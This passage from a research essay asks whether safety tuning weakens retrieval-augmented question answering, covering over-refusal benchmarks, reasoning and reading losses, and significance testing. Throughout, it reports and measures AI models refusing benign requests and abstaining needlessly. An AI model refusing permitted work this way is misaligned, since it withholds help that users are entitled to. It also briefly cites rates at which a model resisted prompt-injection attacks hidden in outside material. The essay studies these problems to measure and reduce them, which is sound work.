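The simplest explanation is that few search queries sound alarming. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for Gemma-2-9B, which refused 14.0 percent of XSTest prompts but only 1.5 percent of the factual questions in SimpleQA, asked without retrieved passages. After further safety tuning, which trained the model to break off partway through a harmful response, it refused 12.8 percent of the XSTest prompts and the same 1.5 percent of the SimpleQA questions. The same kind of tuning increased over-refusal in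 Llama-2, so the result for Gemma may not be typical.

XSTest has no passages, so it shows how a tuned model responds to alarming questions, not alarming documents. In and colleagues included passages in their NQ test but don't report how many contained anything alarming. Neither test compares tuned and untuned readers on harmless questions with harmful passages, which is the case this view concerns.

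### Reducing over-refusal with more training data

In and colleagues argue that over-refusal comes from too little training data and that developers can fix it. When they enlarged the ALTTRAIN dataset from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, refusals on XSTest fell from 31.6 to 2.4 percent (79 prompts to 6) for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 2.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither model became less safe. The smaller model's rate of harmful responses fell from 14.3 to 10.4 percent, and the larger model's stayed just under 5 percent.

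Their explanation is that a larger dataset contains a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests, so the model learns to judge the request and relies less on single words. This is plausible, and so is a simpler contribution from the number of harmless examples, which presumably grew along with the dataset. In and colleagues varied that number separately while keeping the total at 1,000. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how much it matters:

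| Harmless examples out of 1,000 | XSTest prompts refused | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 51.6% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 73.4% |

With 1,000 examples, the model could be safe or free of over-refusals, but not both. With 500 harmless examples, it refused only 2.0 percent of the harmless prompts but gave harmful responses 73.4 percent of the time, not far below the untuned model's 82.2 percent. Only the larger dataset gave good results on both measures.

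Over-refusal also depended on seemingly trivial differences in wording. When In and colleagues paraphrased the fixed line that closes the reasoning in ALTTRAIN's harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals on XSTest fell from 31.6 to 20.4 percent. A slightly different version of a method could therefore have a much higher or lower over-refusal rate than the version tested.

This is strong evidence against the view that making a model safer must always make it refuse more harmless questions, but it is weaker evidence about RAG. For the 3,000-example version, In and colleagues tested over-refusal, harmful requests, mathematics and coding, but they report NQ scores only for the 1,000-example version. The added examples are requests without retrieved passages. A model might learn from them that "kill" is harmless in a question about software and still refuse to answer when a passage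 describes a killing. Developers could test this by adding harmless questions with alarming passages, paired with correct answers, to the tuning data.

### Refusal rates in system cards

The models in these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. Developers report on newer models in system cards, the safety documents published with each release, which generally give less detail about over-refusal than the research papers do.

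OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse legitimate requests or add unnecessary caveats, and that it also handles harmful requests more safely. The tests of legitimate requests especially cover topics that are sensitive or easy to misinterpret. OpenAI presents the result as a chart and gives no refusal rate in the text. Its description of the test doesn't mention retrieved passages.

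OpenAI trains its recent models to produce "safe completions", which give as much help as the safety rules allow, instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. In principle, this should suit RAG well. The answer "jet-black" is safe no matter how violent the passages about Booth are, so a model trained to judge its own output should not withhold it.

The card does include tests in which outside material contains malicious instructions meant to divert the model from the user's task. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent. But a model can resist an attack without completing the task, so these rates don't measure how many harmless questions it answers.

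Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* gives exact rates for three older Claude models: 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5, 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 mainly refused prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Even at the highest of these rates, a model would refuse fewer than 3 in 1,000 benign requests. Again, there is no mention of retrieved passages, and Llama's results in RAGREFUSE suggest that a low refusal rate without harmful passages doesn't guarantee a low rate with them.

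Newer models still show some of this trade-off. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

In a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI warns that tests can underestimate the ability of a model that has learned to refuse some requests with both harmless and harmful uses. It therefore counts such refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model can do. The 64.7 percent calculated for Gemma above is the same kind of upper limit.

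Finally, a separate classifier may block an answer that the model would have given. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and says they will continue to block some benign uses, though with fewer false positives than at the launch of Fable 5. A company that used Fable 5.1 to search its own security documents could lose correct answers this way, and it would need to test the model without the classifiers to find out whether safety tuning caused further losses.

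## The view that safety tuning weakens the ability to answer

On this view, the tuned reader still answers harmless questions but gets more of them wrong. Answering requires three abilities, and tuning could damage any of them. One is recall of facts from training, such as that Booth shot Lincoln. Another is reading, such as finding "jet-black" in a paragraph that is mostly about the stage. The last is reasoning over what it has read. If one passage gives Booth's date of birth as 10 May 1838 and another gives his date of death as 26 April 1865, the reader has to work out that he died at 26, not 27.

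The evidence of damage is strongest for reasoning, which most NQ questions hardly need.

### Reasoning losses in Safety Tax

The term "safety tax" comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They trained two versions of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from Qwen-32B-Instruct, each on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One version was trained on examples from SafeChain and the other on DirectRefusal, their own dataset of one-line reasoning and refusals. Neither set included harmless requests.

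They then tested the models on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they gave the models 1,000 harmful prompts and had a moderation model judge the responses. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful responses |
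|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (untuned) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal model did worse than Qwen-32B-Instruct on all three tests, so it lost more than the reasoning training had added. The SafeChain loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average gives AIME the same weight as the two longer tests, and nearly half of the loss comes from three AIME problems.

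Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled R1 model by only 1.0 point, and they suggest that the loss was smaller because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. The other model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain, while its rate of harmful responses rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues present the losses as a trade-off for safety, but LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer, so some of the damage may come from further training itself, whatever the examples are about.

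The accuracy scores also don't distinguish between a refusal, a hasty guess and a failed calculation. DirectRefusal trains a model to stop thinking after one line, and a model that attempts a competition problem without working through it will usually fail, even if it could have solved the problem with more steps. In that case, tuning has changed how much the model reasons before answering, and prompting it to write out its reasoning might restore its ability to solve the problem.

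### The same data with a lighter method

As a comparison for ALTTRAIN, In and colleagues trained five distilled R1 models on DirectRefusal. They measured reasoning with two of the same tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, plus GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks).

The damage was much smaller except in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose average fell from 72.6 to 55.8 percent. Most of that drop came from HumanEval, where it solved 127 tasks before tuning and 51 afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter model fell only from 76.0 to 75.7 percent, and the other three lost between 0.7 and 4.0 points. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest model was among the least affected, though it also had the lowest score to begin with.

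The 32-billion-parameter result is hard to reconcile with *Safety Tax*, because both groups used the same DeepSeek model and the same dataset. *Safety Tax* reports a loss of 15.2 points on GPQA, while In and colleagues found an average loss of 0.3 points on tests that did not include GPQA. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. But both papers used MATH-500, on which s1.1-32B lost 42.8 points and the DeepSeek model lost 4.8.

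The training method is probably the larger cause. Huang and colleagues updated every parameter, with a learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the parameters) of 0.00005. In and colleagues describe a recipe with a learning rate of 0.00001 and QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen parameters at lower precision. They went through the data 15 times, compared with 5 for Huang and colleagues, but a small correction at a low learning rate still leaves the model closer to where it started. Running both recipes on one model with the same tests would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

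If that explanation is right, the 30.91-point loss reflects aggressive training on an unusually blunt dataset and is not typical of safety tuning.

The full results from In and colleagues also allow a comparison of methods that made the models about equally safe. The table gives averages over the five R1 models, in percent.

| Tuning | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful responses | XSTest prompts refused |
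|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 79.4 | 0.6 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 62.8 | 71.1 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 61.1 | 68.4 | 0.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 58.6 | 8.6 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 64.3 | 19.9 | 27.0 |
| ALTTRAIN | 63.6 | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Models tuned with DirectRefusal and ALTTRAIN gave harmful responses at similar rates and refused about the same share of harmless prompts that sound alarming. But ALTTRAIN kept reasoning accuracy at the untuned model's level, and it beat DirectRefusal at all five model sizes. A model can therefore become much safer without reasoning worse, and the difference in accuracy between the two methods does not seem to come from a general tendency to refuse.

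In and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the examples, since ALTTRAIN keeps the models' usual restatement of the problem and DirectRefusal removes it. They tested this by dropping the restatement from their own examples. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points, as they expected, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.0. When they instead dropped the final step, which tells the model how to proceed after its verdict, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.5. It is plausible that examples should resemble the model's usual reasoning, but these results don't show that the restatement in particular explains the difference.

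Weaker reasoning also doesn't necessarily make RAG answers worse. Training on SafeChain lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 5.5 or 10.6 points, depending on the size of the dataset, but lowered its NQ score by only two questions out of 100. Copying a detail such as a hair colour from a paragraph takes one step, so the loss would matter more for questions that combine several passages, like those in HotpotQA, or for a system that has to compare figures across a company's annual reports. No such test exists for a model trained with DirectRefusal, which would be the most likely to show a loss.

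### Reading losses in InstructGPT

The idea that alignment training could weaken a model's reading comprehension is older than reasoning models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's responses, but its scores fell on several standard benchmarks. Two of these, SQuAD and DROP, test how well a model answers questions about a passage. DROP questions often require counting or subtraction, such as working out a person's age at death.

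OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. The training then maximised

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here r is the reward model's rating of response y to prompt x, and the term with β keeps the model π close to its starting point π₀. The last term, which is the addition, rewards the model for assigning high probability to text z from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. Adding this term reversed much of the performance loss without making people like the responses less, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP.

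This is evidence that preference training can hurt performance on passage-based questions, but it isn't evidence about safety tuning in particular. OpenAI told the people who ranked responses for training to put helpfulness first, so InstructGPT mostly learned to be helpful. The result also shows that developers have had a partial remedy since 2022.

Model size seems to matter too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless. After training, the small models did worse on a range of language benchmarks. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they received only the question, and about as well as before when the prompt included worked examples. This study is more relevant here than the InstructGPT study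 because harmlessness was an explicit training goal, but its benchmarks did not involve retrieval. Similarly, in ALTTRAIN's NQ test, only the smallest model's score fell by more than a question or two.

### Base and instruct models with retrieved passages

A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model also has instruction tuning and usually preference training. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a RAG system and unexpectedly found that base models usually answered more questions correctly. The models received between 1 and 10 retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

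Developers train an instruct model with a template, a fixed layout whose special markers separate the instructions, the user's text and the model's reply. Cuconasu and colleagues ran most of the instruct models with and without the template. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven passage counts they tried.

| Model | NQ: base | NQ: instruct | NQ: instruct with template | TriviaQA: base | TriviaQA: instruct | TriviaQA: instruct with template |
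|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 57.6 | 20.1 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.8 | 18.8 | not tested | 44.7 | 37.2 | not tested |

The base version of Llama 2 outscored the instruct version by 9.23 points on NQ and 17.88 points on TriviaQA when the instruct version ran without its template. With the template, which is how people normally run the model, the gap was far wider.

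One of their examples shows an outright reading error of the kind this view predicts. The question was who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. A retrieved passage says that Danny DeVito got the part in the film *Batman Returns* and mentions in passing that Burgess Meredith had played it on television. The base model answered "Burgess Meredith", and the instruct model with its template answered "Danny DeVito".

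But most of the gap on NQ probably comes from cutting responses short. Cuconasu and colleagues cut off every NQ response after 15 tokens, because the reference answers have at most five. The instruct model's reply about the Penguin opens with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which uses up most of the 15 tokens. The researchers themselves attribute the low scores with templates to wordy responses. Containment scoring doesn't penalize a long answer if it is complete, so wordiness can only have hurt through the cut-off or by leading the model to a wrong answer.

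They also tried a longer prompt, which asked for supporting evidence, included a worked example and allowed 200 tokens. With that prompt and no template, the Llama 2 base model's lead shrank by around half or more, to 3.4 points on NQ and 9.2 on TriviaQA. Mistral moved the other way on NQ, from a 2.5-point lead for the instruct model to a 3.4-point lead for the base model. Llama 2 with its template still averaged only 6.8 percent on NQ with the longer prompt, which the token limit can't explain.

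Llama 3's instruct model had a different problem: without its template, it produced random text when the prompt contained fewer than four passages. On TriviaQA, it scored between 2.6 and 4.4 percent with one to four passages, but 58.6 percent with ten, against 65.1 percent for the base model. The instruct model could clearly still read, so its average of 20.1 percent mostly reflects a prompt it could not handle.

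Abstentions also account for part of the gap. The prompt told the models to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer. On TriviaQA with a single passage, Llama 2's instruct version did so in 30.23 percent of such cases, while the base version almost never did. The base version often gave the right answer from memory instead, which counted as correct. The instruct model may also abstain when the answer is there, as Llama 2 often did in the tests by Adlakha and colleagues. Cuconasu and colleagues checked the effect of abstentions by removing the instruction to abstain. The instruct models improved slightly, but the base models stayed ahead.

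They conclude that instruction tuning and alignment harm a model's performance in RAG. Their evidence supports a loss under their prompts, with open models of at most 8 billion parameters that they compressed to 4-bit precision. However, they also mention that instruct models did slightly better than base models in their earlier study, where the prompt always included the passage with the answer. If tuning had damaged the ability to read a passage, the instruct models should have done worse in that study.

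Safety is also only a small part of the difference between a base model and its instruct version, which has learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation too. Mistral 7B provides a rough check on how much the safety part matters. Its developers released the instruct model without moderation mechanisms, yet it still scored 5.8 points below the base model on TriviaQA, so an instruct model can evidently fall behind without much safety tuning.

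### Cases where instruction tuning helps

Wang, Ping and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) found the opposite effect in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* They studied RETRO, a type of model that retrieves text both during its original training and when it answers. They tuned a 9.5-billion-parameter version and an ordinary GPT model of the same design on 128,000 instruction examples, then tested both on NQ questions with retrieved passages. The GPT model's exact-match score rose from 24.43 to 29.75 percent, and their RETRO variant's score rose from 25.93 to 31.16 percent.

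A follow-up paper, *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2024), extended this to models of 43 and 48 billion parameters. NQ accuracy again rose substantially after instruction tuning. Before tuning, accuracy had stopped rising with model size, which the paper attributes to the models' poor grasp of instructions. The larger models may well have had the answer available but failed to give it in the requested form.

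The scoring method could explain much of the conflict with the results of Cuconasu and colleagues. A base model tends to keep generating text after the answer, so learning to stop raises its exact-match score but not its containment score. The data also differed. The NVIDIA examples came from dialogues, explanations and a large collection of language tasks, and none of the datasets was mainly about safety. The two studies therefore show that instruction tuning can help a RAG reader, but they did not test safety tuning.

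A third comparison comes from search agents, which Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning from both base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5. The instruct versions did better early in training, but the base versions caught up and finished slightly ahead. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy over seven question sets was 42.2 percent for the base version and 41.6 percent for the instruct version. At 7 billion, the base version reached 44.5 percent and the instruct version 42.2 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model less adaptable to new tasks with several steps.

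Their comparison table includes a counterexample, though. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent trained from the instruct model scored 42.9 percent on NQ and 62.3 percent on TriviaQA, while the one trained from the base model scored 39.5 and 56.0. In all these cases, the agent was trained on thousands of questions before the test, which could repair damage from earlier tuning. The results are therefore stronger evidence about which model is the better starting point than about how well an instruct model reads without further training.

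### Reliance on passages and on memory

Tuning could also change how much a reader relies on its passages. Given a passage edited to say that Booth's hair was auburn, a reader that used to repeat the passage might now answer "jet-black" from memory. In a RAG system, this would produce wrong answers whenever the documents are newer or better than the model's training data, though it would not strictly be a loss of ability, since the reader can still find the word "auburn".

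Instruction tuning can have this effect even though it teaches models to follow instructions. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models at intervals during instruction tuning with passages that contradicted what the models had learned earlier. Reliance on the passage rose at first, then declined as training continued, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. They trace the decline to examples in which the passage repeats something the model already knows. The model can fit these examples from memory, and they dominate training once it has learned the ones that depend on the passage.

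By the same reasoning, safety examples could add to the problem, though this is speculation. When a harmful request comes without a passage, the model learns its response without practising the use of one. But Goyal and colleagues studied general instruction data, and training on a small safety dataset may be too brief to have the same effect.

A direct comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version found little difference. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, took NQ questions with their passages and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name or thing of the same type. The models had to choose between the replaced answer, the original answer and "None of the above". Both the base and the chat version gave almost the same probability to the replaced answer as to the original one.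 The multiple-choice format makes this a weak test, because the models also put some probability on tokens that were not among the options.

Zhang and colleagues went on to train models to trust the passage, using reinforcement learning on the same kind of edited text. In simplified form, the reward for a finished response is

- +a if it contains the passage's answer and not the original one,
- −b if it contains neither,
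- −a if it contains the original answer.

In the Booth example, "auburn" adds *a* to the reward, "jet-black" subtracts *a*, and "I can't discuss an assassin" subtracts *b*. One penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and another discourages it from repeating the same string endlessly. Nobody shows the model how to word a good response. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained this way can learn to rely on the passage alone.

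Their method matters here mainly as a possible remedy. If safety tuning did make a reader rely more on its memory and less on the retrieved passages, a developer could counteract this by adding edited passages to the training data. The second line of the reward would also discourage needless refusals and abstentions. Both measures would need some care, since a reader that relies on every passage will also repeat false ones, and one that loses reward for every non-answer may answer when it should abstain.

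### Recall after safety tuning

The most direct evidence on recall comes from the 335 Chinese exam questions that In and colleagues asked without passages. The two S1 models lost accuracy, but the five R1 models changed little on average, scoring 57.3 percent untuned, 57.5 with ALTTRAIN, 56.9 with SafeChain and 56.0 with STAR-1. (The paper's summary gives 59.0 for STAR-1, which doesn't match its scores for the individual models.) STAR-1 scored lower than the untuned model at four of the five sizes, so a small loss is possible. The questions measure recall only roughly, because they also test reasoning and the smallest model scored little better than guessing among four options.

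In one example from *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish. The untuned model found the right verb after several wrong candidates and hundreds of words of reasoning. After SafeChain tuning, the model still tried to answer but no longer found the word. Huang and colleagues suggest that weaker reasoning caused the failure, but it could equally have been poor recall or chance. A request for a swear word is also weak evidence of how tuning affects answers to questions about Olympic medals.

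In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, base models tended to answer from memory when the passages lacked the answer. Llama 2's instruct version gave fewer correct answers than the base version in these cases, even after the instruction to abstain was removed. This does not establish that tuning weakens recall, because the prompt still told both models to extract the answer from the documents. A model that follows instructions better will draw on its memory less, even if tuning has not weakened its recall.

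One proposed link between safety and recall is through shared attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some of these heads carry features related to both refusal and hallucination, so changing one could disturb the other. They show that making a model more truthful weakened its refusals of harmful requests. The shared heads make the reverse plausible, but they don't show that training a model to refuse makes it forget facts.

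Son and colleagues provide closer evidence. In their tests, models that learned safety refusals lost factual accuracy mainly when they learned them before knowledge refusals. Like the gap between DirectRefusal and ALTTRAIN, this suggests that the damage depends on how developers train a model to refuse.

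## Whether the measured differences exceed chance

Most of the measured differences between tuned and untuned readers are a few points. The ALTTRAIN retrieval test used 100 random questions from NQ, so each point is one question, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores.

### The margin on a single score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imagined pool. The tester wants to know the model's accuracy over the whole pool, and the score on the sample is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value:

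SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For R1-8B's score of 76 percent on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 68 to 84 percent.

If the tuned and untuned readers had answered separate sets of 100 questions, both scores would contribute to the margin of error on their difference, which would be about 12 points. No difference in the ALTTRAIN table is that large.

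### Comparing the readers question by question

In fact both readers answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Let b be the number of questions that only the untuned reader gets right (the losses) and c the number that only the tuned reader gets right (the gains). Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the difference in accuracy is Δ = (c − b)/n. Its standard error is

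SE(Δ) = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

When safety tuning loses about as many correct answers as it gains, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is close to √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share whose outcome changes. If 10 of 100 questions change, the standard error is 3.2 points and the margin of error is about 6 points, half of what separate samples of questions would give.

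*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to check whether a compressed or faster version of a model has lost accuracy. It puts d at about 10 percent for such versions. No one has published a value of d for safety tuning on NQ.

They base their check on McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. If tuning has no effect on accuracy, each changed question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

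p = 2 × Σ C(b+c, k) / 2^(b+c)

The sum runs from the larger of b and c up to b + c, and C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the changed questions. By convention, a result is significant if this p-value is below 0.05. Kübler and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 because they look only for losses. Their one-sided test detects losses more easily, but a tester has to choose it before seeing the results.

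### ALTTRAIN's largest drop and SafeChain's largest rise

ALTTRAIN's largest drop was on R1-1.5B, from 54 to 48 correct answers. The p-value depends on how many answers went from correct to incorrect and how many went the other way, but In and colleagues report only the totals. The table gives p-values for some of the possible counts, both for this drop and for the largest difference overall, SafeChain's rise from 74 to 83 on S1-14B.

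| Comparison | Lost | Gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTTRAIN on R1-1.5B (−6) | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |
| SafeChain on S1-14B (+9) | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| | 4 | 13 | 0.049 |
| | 5 | 14 | 0.06 |

The drop is significant only if the tuned model corrected none of the original model's wrong answers. That is unlikely for a model that gets about half the questions wrong, since almost any change to it should correct a few. If 10 answers changed between right and wrong, eight became wrong and two became right, which gives a p-value of 0.11. Without knowing how many questions both models answered correctly, we can't tell whether the drop exceeds chance.

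SafeChain's rise stays significant with up to 17 changed questions, so it is harder to attribute to chance. The evidence that SafeChain improved S1-14B's score is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that the six-question loss reflects damage.

Both differences also stand out partly because they are the extremes of a table with 19 comparisons between a tuned model and its untuned version. With that many comparisons, a few large differences are likely to occur by chance. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. No result in the table could meet that threshold, whatever the overlap. The correction is strict, but even if it covered only the seven ALTTRAIN comparisons, the drop would miss the threshold of 0.007, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.03.

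The tuned R1-1.5B also refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which is still some reason to suspect a real loss on that model. Counting how many of its 52 failed NQ questions the model refused to answer would be a quick check.

### Seven differences from one set of questions

The seven ALTTRAIN differences can also be treated as a small sample. They are −6, 0, 0, −1, +3, +2 and +4 points, with a mean of +0.3 and a standard deviation of 3.3. Dividing the standard deviation by √7 gives a standard error of 1.2 points. With only seven values, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 2.45 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −2.8 to +3.3 points.

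For the five R1 models alone, which are the cleaner comparison, the mean is −0.8, with an interval from −4.9 to +3.3. For STAR-1 on the same models, the mean is +0.2, with an interval from −2.9 to +3.3. A large average loss is therefore unlikely for these models on these questions, but a loss of two or three points is still possible.

It is tempting to pool the models and count 700 trials, which would seem to give a narrower interval. But the trials aren't independent. If one of the questions comes with a misleading passage, and ALTTRAIN makes models more likely to trust it, several models may lose the same question for the same reason. The seven losses would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials that the data are worth:

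effective trials = 700 / (1 + 6ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two models' changes on the same question. The data are equivalent to 700 independent trials at ρ = 0, 175 at ρ = 0.5, and 100 at ρ = 1. Miller found that accounting for the correlation between questions that share a passage in DROP tripled one model's standard error.

With the individual results, a tester could fix this problem by adding up each question's changes across the seven models and treating the 100 sums as the data.

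The interval of about three points either way doesn't treat the 700 trials as independent, but it is probably still too narrow for NQ as a whole. If the 100 questions suit tuned models unusually well, all seven differences shift upwards together, and the spread between them doesn't reflect that shift. The models are not a random sample either, since DeepSeek trained five of the seven on output from the same R1 model.

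### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A small test can easily miss a real loss. Kübler and colleagues give the approximate probability that their one-sided test detects a true loss of size δ:

power = 1 − Φ( 1.645 − δ √(n/d) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent threshold. If 10 percent of 100 questions change outcome and the true loss is two points, the power is about 16 percent, so about five in six such tests would find no significant difference. The loss would have to be about eight points for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

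A model's score can also stay the same when its answers change. R1-7B scored 73 percent before and after ALTTRAIN, which could mean that no answer changed or that it lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

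To show that tuning does little or no harm, a tester needs a non-inferiority test. The tester first fixes a margin ε, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The tester then assumes that tuning lowers performance by at least ε, and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The tuned reader passes if the lower limit of the confidence interval for Δ is above −ε.

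Two hypothetical results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test. Both use a margin of two points and a one-sided 5 percent level, which puts the lower limit 1.645 standard errors below Δ.

- A tuned reader loses 5 of 100 questions and gains 5. The scores are identical, but the lower limit is −5.2 points, so the reader fails.
- A tuned reader loses 85 of 1,600 questions and gains 75. Its score is 0.6 points lower, but the lower limit is −1.9 points, so it passes.

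Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the data satisfy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of choosing a round number. A loss of two points might be acceptable to a company whose staff check every answer but not to a hospital.

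In and colleagues conclude that ALTTRAIN preserves the untuned models' performance, but they don't state a margin, which is common. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to the original and found no margin declared in advance for any of them. The ALTTRAIN average would narrowly fail with a margin of two points, since the one-sided lower limit for the seven differences is −2.1. It would pass with a margin of three, but choosing three now would mean setting the margin after seeing the results, which the rule is meant to prevent.

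### How many questions would be enough

The number of questions needed for a non-inferiority test is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · d / ε²

where z₁ = 1.645 for a one-sided 5 percent level and z₂ = 0.842 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of passing if tuning truly has no effect. If 10 percent of questions change outcome and the margin is two points, then

n = 2.487² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550

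or more than 15 times as many as In and colleagues used. Singh applies the same formula to equivalence tests, which have to rule out a gain as well as a loss. For that purpose it is too optimistic, and the usual formula gives about 2,140. A safety test only needs to rule out a loss, so 1,550 is the right figure here.

The number of questions required is sensitive to every input. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a stricter significance level of 2.5 percent, which raises the number to about 1,960. At the original level, a one-point margin would require about 6,200 questions. A two-point margin would require about as many if the true loss were one point, because the test would then have to distinguish values only one point apart.

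The 10 percent figure is a guess based on compressed models, and safety tuning may well change more answers than compression does. Singh's median across all tasks was 12 percent, and a quarter of the comparisons were above 22 percent. For two different models of similar accuracy, a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) implies that d is about p(1 − p). At 76 percent accuracy, d is about 18 percent, which raises the required number to about 2,800.

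NQ is large enough for most of these tests. If short answers are as common in its development and test sets as in the dataset overall, each set contains roughly 2,800 usable questions. In and colleagues limited the length of responses to save costs, and may have limited the number of questions for the same reason. But they tested every model on all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, so they could probably have afforded a similar number of factual questions.

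The SafeSearch tests were larger, with 500 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. If 10 percent of the questions changed outcome, the margin of error on a difference would be about 2.8 points for a single run, and somewhat less for the three-run averages that Zhan and colleagues reported. The losses they found on these tests, up to 1.3 points, are well within that margin. Their clearest loss, 6.4 points on Bamboogle with the simpler reward, is borderline. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the margin for a single run is 5.5 points if 10 percent of outcomes change and 7.8 points if 20 percent do.

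### Running the same model twice

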